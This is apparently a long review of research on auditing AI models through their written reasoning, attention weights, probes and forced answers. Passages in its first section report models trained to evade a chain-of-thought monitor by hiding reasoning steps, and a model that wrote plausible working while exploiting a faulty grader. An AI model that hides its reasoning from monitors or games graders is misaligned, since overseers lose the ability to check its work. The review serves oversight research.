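Thinking aloud barely affects people's average performance on a task, but developers train models to write out their reasoning before they answer because it raises accuracy. By the standards of think-aloud research, such an effect on performance is extreme reactivity. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next, so the text is the model's working memory as well as its report.

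If a model needs to write a step down to reach the answer, an auditor can read that step. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. In some runs they also rewarded it when a text monitor that read its reasoning predicted a wrong answer. The model learned to leave out steps and do them internally. Its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to almost 60%.

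The missing steps had therefore helped the model solve the equations. But it still solved more than half of the equations without them, and a seven-billion-parameter version could evade the monitor almost completely while still scoring well.

Written reasoning can also help a model without accurately reporting how it reached its answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models only on valid solutions to school-style arithmetic problems. A program generated the problems so that another program could check every step of a solution. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. More than half of those solutions had the right form and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, a step that should add Q and w might add A and w instead,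 and still give the right total because A and Q both equal 21.

An invalid solution can still be faithful. If the model really did add A, the text reports its mistake accurately. Puduppully and colleagues accordingly say that they did not measure faithfulness. They also trained models on damaged solutions:

- With light shuffling, at a level of 10%, no solution passed the checks, but accuracy on the hardest problems was 60.1%, compared with 58.0% for models trained on intact solutions. At 30%, it fell to 27.8%.
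- With solutions taken from unrelated problems, models still answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of difficulty they had trained on. Most of these successes were on short problems. On problems with fifteen operations accuracy was about 20%, not far above the 15% that a model would score by always answering zero.

The models could evidently solve short problems without meaningful notes. Longer problems seem to need notes with some content, though the notes can contain enough errors to fail every check.

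Training also shapes what the text looks like. Many reasoning models have practised on thousands of problems with a reward for the final answer alone, unlike people in a think-aloud study. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on difficult mathematics with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number, and the instructions hinted at this loophole. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, yet the model learned to write plausible working, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the loophole. The text monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. The text became less informative even without the pressure that training had put on the reasoning itself in Google's run.

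### Testing whether the text carries the decision

If a model uses its written reasoning as working memory, disrupting that reasoning should change the answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) turns this idea into a score, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). A language model processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers run the model on a question with reasoning and again without it. They then repeat the run with reasoning, but at one layer they overwrite the hidden states of the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning. If a reference answer becomes less probable, something at those positions affected the model's answer.

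Overwriting any part of a model can disturb it, so the researchers also overwrite the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. They measure each effect as a drop in the logarithm of the answer's probability and count an increase as zero. For each layer:

CMI = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

If overwriting the reasoning causes a drop of 0.6 and the control causes a drop of 0.2, the CMI is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A score of 1 means only the reasoning positions mattered. The score is 0 if they mattered no more than the control positions, or if both drops are too small to measure reliably. The researchers call 1 minus the CMI "bypass".

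The study tested 11 models on 20 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of general knowledge. Most of the effect was confined to a few layers, so averages over all layers were low, with a maximum of 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was specially trained in reasoning, averaged 0.082, while phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, averaged 0.0065 and Qwen3-4B scored zero. In a separate test on 20 school mathematics problems, an older chatbot model, DialoGPT-large, scored zero on five and up to 0.868 on the others. Problems that needed more computation tended to score higher, as one would expect if the text serves as working memory.

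A low CMI is weak evidence that a model bypassed the written reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that the model may have read the reasoning in an early layer and moved the information to other tokens, in which case overwriting the reasoning later has no effect. They also report near-total bypass on ten questions about common misconceptions, but the prompt template for those questions contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and then the answer, so there was no reasoning to bypass.

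A high CMI is also limited evidence that a model relies on the meaning of its written reasoning, because overwriting a hidden state removes everything the model computed at that position, including information unrelated to the word's meaning. The model could be using those positions for calculations that the words do not describe. In the general-knowledge and mathematics tests, the reasoning came from the datasets, so the scores show how models use text they are given. The tests used few prompts and small models, so the index is more valuable as a method than for its results so far.

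Other measures of whether the answer depends on the text also need checking. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports testing several on two models that an outside criterion had already ranked. Every measure showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but one based on masking attention ranked them in the wrong order. Without the outside criterion, that measure would have appeared to work.

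### When agreement counts as evidence

A person's speech and gaze have a common source in the brain, but they are separate behaviours and researchers record them with separate instruments. A model's text, attention weights and activations all come from one computation, and the text then becomes input to its later steps. If a probe of the activations near the end of the reasoning indicates that a professor's opinion influenced the answer, it may only have detected the word "professor" in what the model had already written. Its agreement with a word search for "professor" would then not be additional evidence that the opinion influenced the answer.

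Psychologists' standard terms for this problem come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Measures have convergent validity if different methods of measuring the same thing agree. They have discriminant validity if they do not agree too closely with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows only that the measurement is repeatable, and agreement is stronger evidence of validity the more the methods differ.

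One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren's character, which used classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The scores depended far more on the method than on the trait. A researcher who had only the classmates' ratings could have mistaken the 0.74 correlation for a finding about the children's character.

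An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a text monitor and a probe by having each score two things, such as whether a tag influenced the answer and how difficult the question was. The two influence scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with either difficulty score. If the probe's influence score correlates just as strongly with difficulty, the probe may be detecting difficulty and working only because models rely on tags more when they are unsure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these criteria to 56 AI benchmarks, testing whether benchmarks of the same ability rank models more alike than benchmarks of different abilities do.

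Convergence can fail even among methods that read the same text, as it did for the three ways of classifying Young's hint cases. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gives the rate for each:

| Method | Share judged to acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|
| Word search | 74.4% |
| Word search, with three language models voting on the cases it missed | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

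The voting covered only the cases that the word search had not caught, so the word search and the version with voting had to agree on the 74.4% that it had. That agreement is no evidence that either is right. Claude judged every case afresh and could disagree in either direction. On hints from a professor, the version with voting found an acknowledgment in 883 cases where Claude did not, while Claude found one in only two cases where the version with voting did not. Claude required the hint to be a stated reason, so merely mentioning it did not count. The choice of method also changed how models ranked against each other. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the version with voting and seventh under Claude.

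Researchers can use hint tests to check a probe. Because they know which answers the tag changed, they can select those where the text never mentions the tag and see whether the probe still responds. They also need cases where the tag had no effect, since a probe that only detects the tag's presence would respond to those too.

### What activations can add in principle

A model's activations may contain information that its written reasoning leaves out. Anwar and colleagues prove a limit on how much this information can help an ideal monitor, one that uses the true probability of each possibility given its input and always chooses the most likely.

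Suppose ten runs have the same prompt and identical reasoning, but four answers followed a hidden tag and six did not. An ideal monitor that sees only the text must treat all ten alike. Its best guess for each run is "did not follow", which is right six times out of ten.

Now suppose the activations divide the runs into two groups of five. Four answers followed the tag in the first group, and none did in the second. A monitor with access to the activations can guess "followed" for the first group and "did not follow" for the second. It is right nine times out of ten, a gain of 30 percentage points.

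Seeing the activations can never make an ideal monitor worse on average, because it could always ignore them and give the same answer as before. This establishes the lower limit. The upper limit takes three steps:

1. Activations help only by changing the monitor's probabilities. In the example, the probability that the answer followed the tag moves from 40% to either 80% or zero. The gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average size of such changes, added up over the possible verdicts.
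2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that new information can change probabilities by only so much. The size of the change is at most the square root of twice the information gained.
3. Averaging over all runs gives the conditional mutual information, *I*. This is how much the activations reveal about the verdict to someone who already has the prompt and the text.

Together, these give:

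0 ≤ accuracy with activations − accuracy with text alone ≤ √(2*I*)

If the text already contains everything relevant that the activations do, *I* is zero and so is the gain. In the example, *I* is about 0.42 nats (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69). This limits the gain to 0.92, which is too loose to be informative because the actual gain is 0.30. The limit is more useful when the activations add almost nothing. For example, an *I* of 0.005 nats limits the gain to 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

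Anwar and colleagues focus mainly on properties of the output, such as whether code cheats on its tests. But the steps above hold for any property that is definitely true or false of each run, including whether a tag changed the answer.

They also calculate how much the text itself must reveal. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, an ideal text monitor can reach 70% accuracy only if the text removes at least 12% of the uncertainty about the answer. The minimum rises to 53% for 90% accuracy and 92% for 99% accuracy. Fairly informative text can therefore still reveal far too little for a reliable audit.

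Adding activations may not improve a real monitor, which has to estimate the probabilities from training examples. Activations give it thousands of extra numbers, and some will match the right verdict in those examples only by chance. If the monitor learns to rely on them, it can do worse on new examples than a monitor that reads only the text.

Real text monitors also fall short of the ideal, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. The "information gap" arises when the monitor misjudges what output the reasoning will lead to. "Elicitation error" arises when the monitor would misjudge the property it is checking for even if it saw the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are not yet good at hiding information in innocent-looking text. If so, better monitors could recover some of what auditors miss without examining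 activations.

### The objection to calling it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling this text "thoughts" or "reasoning traces", because those terms imply that it shows how the model reached its answer, which in their view nobody has established. They criticise the developers of DeepSeek-R1 for celebrating an "aha moment" in its output. They argue that when a model writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more token in the input, whereas a person says it because something in their mind has just changed.

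They support this with experiments like the one on swapped solutions. Models trained on maze problems kept or improved their accuracy when the search records in their training data came from other mazes. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy without necessarily making the records more valid. In a study with human participants, seeing a model's reasoning or a summary of it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text helps models and some passages may look like reasoning, but say that users cannot rely on the resemblance. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) applies the argument to safety and calls it unwise to depend on this text for monitoring in critical settings until there is better evidence.

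The study of misplaced trust is a direct warning to anyone who audits by reading. The maze experiments are less decisive because they used models trained from scratch on an artificial notation. Commercial models learn from vast amounts of human writing and may use words in something closer to their ordinary sense. In more than half of the cases in Young's hint tests, reading the chain of thought exposed a hint that the visible answer had left out, so reading it is useful whether or not it counts as thought.

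Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution instead. This works for a maze or a proof, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, since the model may have reached a defensible decision for an indefensible reason.

Model reasoning also differs from human think-aloud reports in content. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, coded about 192,000 model traces and 54 human ones for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals and backtracking. People used more abstraction, while models relied more on working forward one step at a time. The human sample is small, but the difference is a reason not to assume findings about think-aloud reports apply to models.

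Psychometrics, the study of mental testing, offers a way to use a model's written reasoning without assuming that it records thought. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, treat this reasoning as a claim to check against outside criteria, as test researchers already do with think-aloud reports. They had four language models solve fraction subtraction problems and label each step with the skill it used, such as borrowing from the whole number. They compared these labels with the skills each problem required.

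On ten problems that needed all four skills, three of the models labelled every skill and got every answer right. GPT-4o mini labelled all four skills on eight problems but solved only five, so complete labels did not guarantee a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested discriminant validity, though they did not call it that, with six problems that did not need every skill. The models matched between 95.8% and 100% of the entries, compared with the 62.5% they would have matched by listing all four skills each time.

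The results were weaker on 11 problems from an established test. The labels matched an expert's list of required skills on 80.9% of entries, compared with 87.7% when the models simply listed the skills without solving the problems. The traces showed that in some mismatches, the model had used a skill inside a step with a different label. In others, the expert's list may have been wrong. Two statistical methods applied to the answers of 536 test-takers cast doubt on three of the expert's entries, and the models had usually left out two of those three. Since the test-takers' answers did not depend on the models, this agreement is evidence against those two entries.

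Zhang and colleagues note that their method analyses text, not internal computation, and that nobody independently checked the labels the models gave their own steps. The method also depends on a list of what the task should involve. A metadata tag that changed the answer would not be on that list, and the coding would miss the tag if the model never mentioned it.

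## Does attention to an image region show that the model used it?

Attention weights show where a model could draw information from at each step, but not whether that information affected the answer. They still appeal to auditors because they cover the whole input, including things nobody thought to check for, and because the model computes them anyway. Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Images are well suited to testing whether attention reflects use because people can mark the region that contains the answer and compare it with where the model attended.

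### From patches to a map

A vision-language model cuts an image into small square patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and an adapter converts that list into the format the language model uses for words. The converted lists, called visual tokens, enter the input alongside the question. In the models discussed here, these tokens stay the same while the model writes its reasoning.

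Each layer of the language model contains many attention heads, which look up information in earlier tokens. A head computes a query vector *q* for the current token and a key vector *kᵢ* for each token *i* it can look up. How well the two match gives a score, *sᵢ* = *q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors. The softmax formula turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

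aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head then adds together a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to these weights. A patch with a large weight but a small value vector may therefore contribute very little to the head's output, and later layers may not use that contribution.

Suppose a model looks at a bar chart split into four patches and writes that the bar for 2021 is the tallest. For simplicity, all the text so far counts as one token. Head A gives the text a score of 2, patch 2 a score of 1 and the other patches 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 13.11, so patch 2 gets an attention weight of 2.72/13.11, or 0.207. Head B has its own scores and gives patch 3 more weight than the other patches.

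| Token | Head A | Head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text so far | 0.564 | 0.700 | 0.632 |
| Patch 1 | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| Patch 2 (the 2021 bar) | 0.207 | 0.050 | 0.129 |
| Patch 3 | 0.076 | 0.150 | 0.113 |
| Patch 4 | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.058 |

The last column is a simple attention map. The image as a whole receives 0.368 of the attention. Patch 2, which the text cites, receives 0.129, about 1.6 times the average of the other three patches. An auditor can compute an AUROC by treating the patches in the cited region as the true cases. Patch 2 receives more attention than any other patch, so the AUROC is 1. If the text had cited patch 4, which receives the least, the AUROC would be 0, and the auditor would have found a mismatch between the text and the attention map.

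The average doesn't show that head B favoured a different patch. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer has 1,152 such columns at every step, so the map depends heavily on which ones the auditor includes. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose layers by testing each one on about 100 questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. For Gemma-3-4B, the average AUROC for locating the evidence was 0.65 across all layers and 0.80 across the best tenth.

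The best layers also differ between models. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) found them among the first six layers of two Qwen3-VL models but around the middle of GLM-4.6V-Flash. A map built from the wrong layers could show a mismatch where none exists.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied attention weights in text classifiers much smaller than today's models. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of how much each word mattered. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the explanation.

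Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce such weights. They also argued that the existence of one explanation doesn't make another false. They proposed stricter tests, such as checking whether a model does any worse with uniform weights. If it doesn't, attention can hardly explain its predictions.

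In 2020, Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. Attention weights can therefore mislead, at least when someone trains a model to make them do so. Experiments are needed to test whether the weights track what an ordinary model relies on.

### High attention without use

A vision-language model that answers wrongly may never have found the relevant part of the image, or may have found it and failed to use it. Liu and colleagues compared attention inside and outside the boxes marking the evidence, separately for right and wrong answers. In several model families, the deeper layers gave much more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. The paper plots this attention by layer but doesn't report how often the pattern occurs.

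They then darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention and asked the question again. Across eight models and four tests of reading text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B it rose from 38.5% to 49.6%. Simply telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence changed their scores by less than one point.

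These gains suggest that the maps marked useful evidence that the models were not fully using. However, four of the eight models used maps from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting their own attention took too much memory, so their gains are not evidence of where they themselves had attended. The four models that used their own maps still gained 5.5 points on average. But the darkened images also came with an instruction to answer only in words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches.

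A stronger test introduces a known source of error. Lyu, Shi and Wang (*Seeing Is Not Checking*, 2026) started a model's reasoning with one false sentence about the image, such as one giving the wrong colour for a bathroom wall, and let the model continue. They tested ten open-weight reasoning models on 3,000 items: 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes, 1,000 charts and 1,000 mathematics problems shown as page images. Each false sentence changed one fact and implied a particular wrong answer.

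For comparison, the researchers also gave the models either a true sentence or a neutral one about examining the image carefully. They scored each model only on items it had answered correctly both with no added sentence and with the true one, so the failures were not simply due to an inability to perceive the image.

| Average over ten models | Everyday scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
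| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Correct after the false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the answer implied by the false sentence | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

On everyday scenes, the share of correct answers after the false sentence ranged from 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B. Uncertainty about the image does not explain the failures, because the average was only 47.5% even on items where a model had given its original answer a probability of at least 99%.

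Models corrected the false sentence much more often when they could check it against text instead of a photograph. When Lyu and colleagues replaced each photograph with a written description containing the true fact, the average correction rate rose from 50% to 86% on items that the models could solve in both forms. The researchers had to add the fact to some descriptions, but the gap was still 30.5 percentage points among 390 descriptions that needed no addition.

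Almost every model corrected the false sentence less often when it began with "Looking at the image". On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.6-35B's correction rate fell from 85.4% to 43.3%. A model's written claim that it looked at the image is therefore poor evidence that it checked the image.

To see whether the models had stopped attending to the image, the researchers replayed the recorded reasoning of four of them. They measured attention to the image in four middle layers, over up to 100 tokens after the planted sentence. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and item type, attention did not clearly differ between runs that adopted the falsehood and runs that recovered. In the other three, the recovered runs had 30–36% more attention on the image.

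An auditor might have learned something from InternVL3.5-8B's attention to the particular object, but almost nothing from MiMo-VL-7B's. On everyday scenes, InternVL attended to the object 1.5 times as densely as to the rest of the image when it adopted the falsehood, and 3.1 times as densely when it recovered. For MiMo, the figures were 3.9 and 3.8. Even for InternVL, a difference in averages doesn't show how well attention would separate individual answers.

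If a lack of attention had caused the errors, adding attention should have reduced them. The researchers tried two ways of steering attention in these two models. One doubled the scores of the visual tokens before the softmax, and the other raised them by an amount that varied from step to step. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. Doubling a negative score makes it more negative, so the first method may not have increased attention to every patch.

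The researchers also added a sentence telling the model to check the claim against the image. This raised recovery on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 points for all ten models, but made some models doubt true statements. In the four models whose attention they tracked, attention to the image rose briefly and returned to its usual level within about 30 tokens, whether or not the model went on to correct its answer.

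Training worked better than this. When researchers trained InternVL3.5-8B on examples of reasoning that checked and corrected the false sentence, its share of correct answers rose from 61.1% to 88.4%. Training on the same items with true sentences raised it only to 69.6%. Training on the corrections also helped with false sentences beginning "Looking at the image", which had not appeared in training.

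The written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to what the models had done. Two language models labelled a sample of 3,000 runs. Among runs that ended in the false answer, the reasoning mentioned a conflict with the image in only 2.4% or 7.3% of cases, depending on the labeller. In more than half of the recoveries, the reasoning used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence. Across the full set of runs, the reasoning explicitly settled on the false answer in 2,914 cases, but the model still gave the correct answer in 742 of them.

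### Low attention without error

Attention to an image normally falls as a model reasons. Raghu and Pandev tested three reasoning models on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks and had people draw boxes around the evidence in the images. They measured attention at seven points between the first token of the reasoning and the last token of the answer. Average attention to the evidence fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 57% to 91% according to the full results. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level science questions, it fell from 0.029 to 0.003.

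Part of this fall probably occurs because softmax weights must add up to 1, so every new token takes a share of the attention. If the text in the bar chart example grows by one token with a score of 2, head A's weight on patch 2 drops from 0.207 to 0.133, even though the patch's score has not changed. In the two Qwen models, the evidence received a growing share of the attention that remained on the image. Length was not the only factor, however. In a model that predicted errors from both response length and attention to the image during reasoning, more attention still went with correct answers in 148 of 180 fits.

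Low attention would be useful to auditors if it revealed errors that other signals miss. Raghu and Pandev started with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. Averaged over the whole response, entropy was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations. They then built error detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. Adding attention to entropy improved the detectors' AUROC in only 4 of 18 tests.

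The link between low attention to the image and wrong answers varied by task. On MMMU-Pro, confident answers with little attention to the image were wrong 15 to 40 percentage points more often than those with more attention. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, none of the confident, low-attention answers were wrong. These groups contained only about two to eight answers each, so the sizes of the differences are very uncertain. A statistical model fitted to all the answers supported the higher error rate on MMMU-Pro for two of the three AI models.

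The researchers also tried using low attention as a veto. A detector based on entropy first set aside the riskiest 10% of answers. The researchers then swapped the kept answers with the least attention to the image for some that the detector had set aside. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, this lowered the error rate among the kept answers by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro but raised it by 1.9 points on MathVista. The veto helped in 6 of the 18 tests and hurt in 12.

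A likely explanation is that a model can read the numbers off a diagram early, write them down and finish with algebra, with little further need for the image. An auditor who treats low attention as a warning therefore needs to know beforehand whether the task requires the model to keep using the image.

### Learning which weights matter

The best case for attention comes from treating the weights as raw data. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator to predict from those weights what would happen if the model could not see part of the image. Measuring this directly takes many extra runs, while the original run already produces the attention weights.

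Training the estimator takes four steps:

1. A separate vision model groups the patches into regions with similar content, usually between 16 and 128 per image.
2. For each piece of reasoning and each region, the researchers record the average attention weight in every head. This gives one number per head, or 1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.
3. They hide random sets of regions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights exactly zero. They then measure how much less probable the original piece of reasoning becomes. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples.
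4. They fit one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of the attention numbers correlates as closely as possible with the measured effects.

The effect of hiding region *R* on a piece of reasoning *S* is:

Δ = log p(S | full image) − log p(S | image without R)

If hiding the region lowers the probability of *S* from 0.20 to 0.05, the effect is log 4, or about 1.39. The estimator is meant to predict this effect from attention alone. It gives some attention heads large coefficients and others small or negative ones, whereas an ordinary attention map weights all heads equally.

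Kang and colleagues tested it on four reasoning models and five kinds of task, including documents, charts and mathematics. They measured how closely each method's predictions matched the ranking of the real effects, and how far the log-probability fell when they hid the method's five highest-ranked regions.

| Method | Rank correlation with real effects | Drop after hiding the top five regions |
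|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Raw attention, averaged | about 0.40 | about 0.3 |
| Trained estimator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Hiding regions and measuring directly | 0.72 | 1.02 |

A drop of 1.00 means that the text becomes about 37% as probable as before. The estimator came very close to direct measurement and was about 71 times faster. Raw attention did only slightly better than random scores. Random scores should have a correlation near zero, so their correlation of 0.30 suggests that the test inflates every method's result, possibly because hiding more regions tends to have a larger effect, whichever regions they are. The gaps between methods are therefore more informative than the correlations themselves.

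Attention weights evidently contain a good deal of information about influence, but the auditor needs real ablations to extract it. The estimator also must be trained separately for each model, and it transfers imperfectly between tasks. When the researchers trained it only on mathematics and tested it on documents, the correlation for Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.54, compared with 0.74 after training on a mixture of tasks. It did better on medical scans, with a correlation of 0.67 without retraining.

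A more serious problem for auditing is that the estimator learned only from runs that ended in correct answers. On runs that ended in wrong answers, its predictions became less accurate from about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. Kang and colleagues suggest using that decline as a warning sign. They also found that the estimated influence shifted more between regions in failed runs. A detector based on this shifting reached an AUROC of 0.69 after 30% of the reasoning, which is better than guessing but far from enough to identify individual failures reliably.

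The estimator also predicts which image regions support the text, which may differ from what decided the answer. A region can make the sentence "the cap is black" more probable even if the model then answers "red" for another reason. Because the test keeps all earlier text in place, a region the model has already described may seem unimportant later, when the model can get the same content from the text.

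### What an auditor can infer

Low attention to a region is weak evidence that the region did not matter. The model may have used the region earlier and stored information from it in the text tokens. This could have happened before the reasoning began, because the tokens of a question that follows an image can also attend to it. Ruling out direct use would require attention weights of zero from every later token in every head and layer, but softmax weights are never exactly zero unless attention is blocked. Even blocking attention to a region may not remove all its information, since the vision encoder can mix that information into neighbouring patches.

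High attention to a region makes it less likely that the model overlooked it, so an auditor investigating an error can give more weight to other explanations, such as misreading. High attention doesn't show that the model read the region correctly or that the region affected the answer.

A mismatch between the text and the attention map is a reason to test further. The text may omit the real source of the answer, but it is also possible that the model attended to the cited region earlier or that the map uses the wrong layers. The auditor can hide the cited region and the attended region, one at a time, and see which change alters the answer.

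A match between a model's written reasoning and its attention also doesn't show that the model used the image region. When MiMo-VL-7B adopted a planted false sentence, its reasoning was about the right object and its attention was concentrated there. An auditor comparing the two would have found nothing wrong, even though the sentence had changed the answer.

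## What do confidence probes and forced answers reveal?

Confidence probes and forced answers help auditors estimate when a model settled on its answer. Probes use the model's activations, and forced answers use its behaviour. If the answer was predictable before the model wrote any reasons, those reasons may not have produced it.

### Building a probe

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, built probes to detect whether an earlier step of a calculation contained an error. The method has five steps:

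1. **Collect activations.** The researchers run the model on many inputs and save the hidden state *hₜ* of every token *t* at every layer. In their models, each hidden state was a list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers.
2. **Label them.** The label here is 1 if the earlier step contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. In a probe for the model's final answer, the label is the option the model eventually chose.
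3. **Pool over tokens.** Inputs differ in length, so the researchers reduce the *T* hidden states of each input to a single list, *a*.
4. **Fit a readout.** Logistic regression finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that turn *a* into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*a* + *b*))).
5. **Test on held-out questions.** All versions of a question should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could do well just by recognising the question.

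The simplest way to pool is to keep only the last token's hidden state. Mean pooling takes the average of all of them:

a = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

Attention pooling learns which tokens to count most. In a simple version, the probe learns a query vector *q* and applies the same softmax formula that attention heads use:

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

a = Σₜ αₜhₜ

These weights belong to the probe, so they don't show where the model itself attended. Suppose one token in 100 carries a signal of 4 and the others carry 0. Mean pooling dilutes the signal to 0.04. If the probe's query gives that token a score of 5 and the others 0, the token gets a weight of 0.60 and the pooled signal is 2.4.

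### Forcing an answer

To force an answer, a researcher cuts off the chain of thought, adds the marker that ends it and the first words of an answer, and records the probability of each option. Repeating this at many points shows how early the forced answer starts to match the final one consistently. This is the closest available measure to a person's response time, though it measures position in the text rather than time.

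Forcing an answer cuts the model's reasoning short, which puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with probes on smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Forced answers matched the final answer less often than the probes' predictions did, and in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, they became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. The paper suggests that these models may have answered from whatever calculation was in progress when the reasoning was cut. A forced answer that differs from the final one is therefore weak evidence that the model was still undecided.

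### When the answer becomes predictable

Boppana and colleagues tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps of reasoning. At each point in the model's reasoning, the researchers used three methods to predict its final answer, whether right or wrong: an attention-pooling probe, a forced answer and a text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

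On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were usually correct from the start, while the monitor's accuracy rose to match theirs only as the reasoning went on. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. On GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

These patterns were compared by measuring how differently the accuracy of two methods changed as the reasoning progressed. The measure is near zero if both improve at the same rate, and large if one improves while the other stays flat.

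| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but only moderate for GPT-OSS. The measure ignores any constant lead the probe has over the monitor, so 0.012 does not mean that the text revealed everything the probe could detect. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answer still stayed ahead of the monitor.

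Part of the early gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option. The probe could use anything the model had computed from the question. If a question asks for the capital of France, a reader can guess before the model writes a word that a good model will answer "Paris", but this monitor could not use that knowledge. The gap therefore shows how late the answer became clear in the text, which may be well after an informed reader could have predicted it.

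Much of the later reasoning on MMLU was unnecessary for getting the answer right. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they saved 67.7% of the tokens and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, the same rule saved 33.4% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, so some of the reasoning was unnecessary even on hard questions.

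Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the same MMLU questions, average probe accuracy rose from 55.4% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% for one with 32 billion. The smallest model's answer became predictable mainly in the second half of its reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar pattern in five smaller models without special training in reasoning. When the task was to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, probes on the last token before the reasoning began predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

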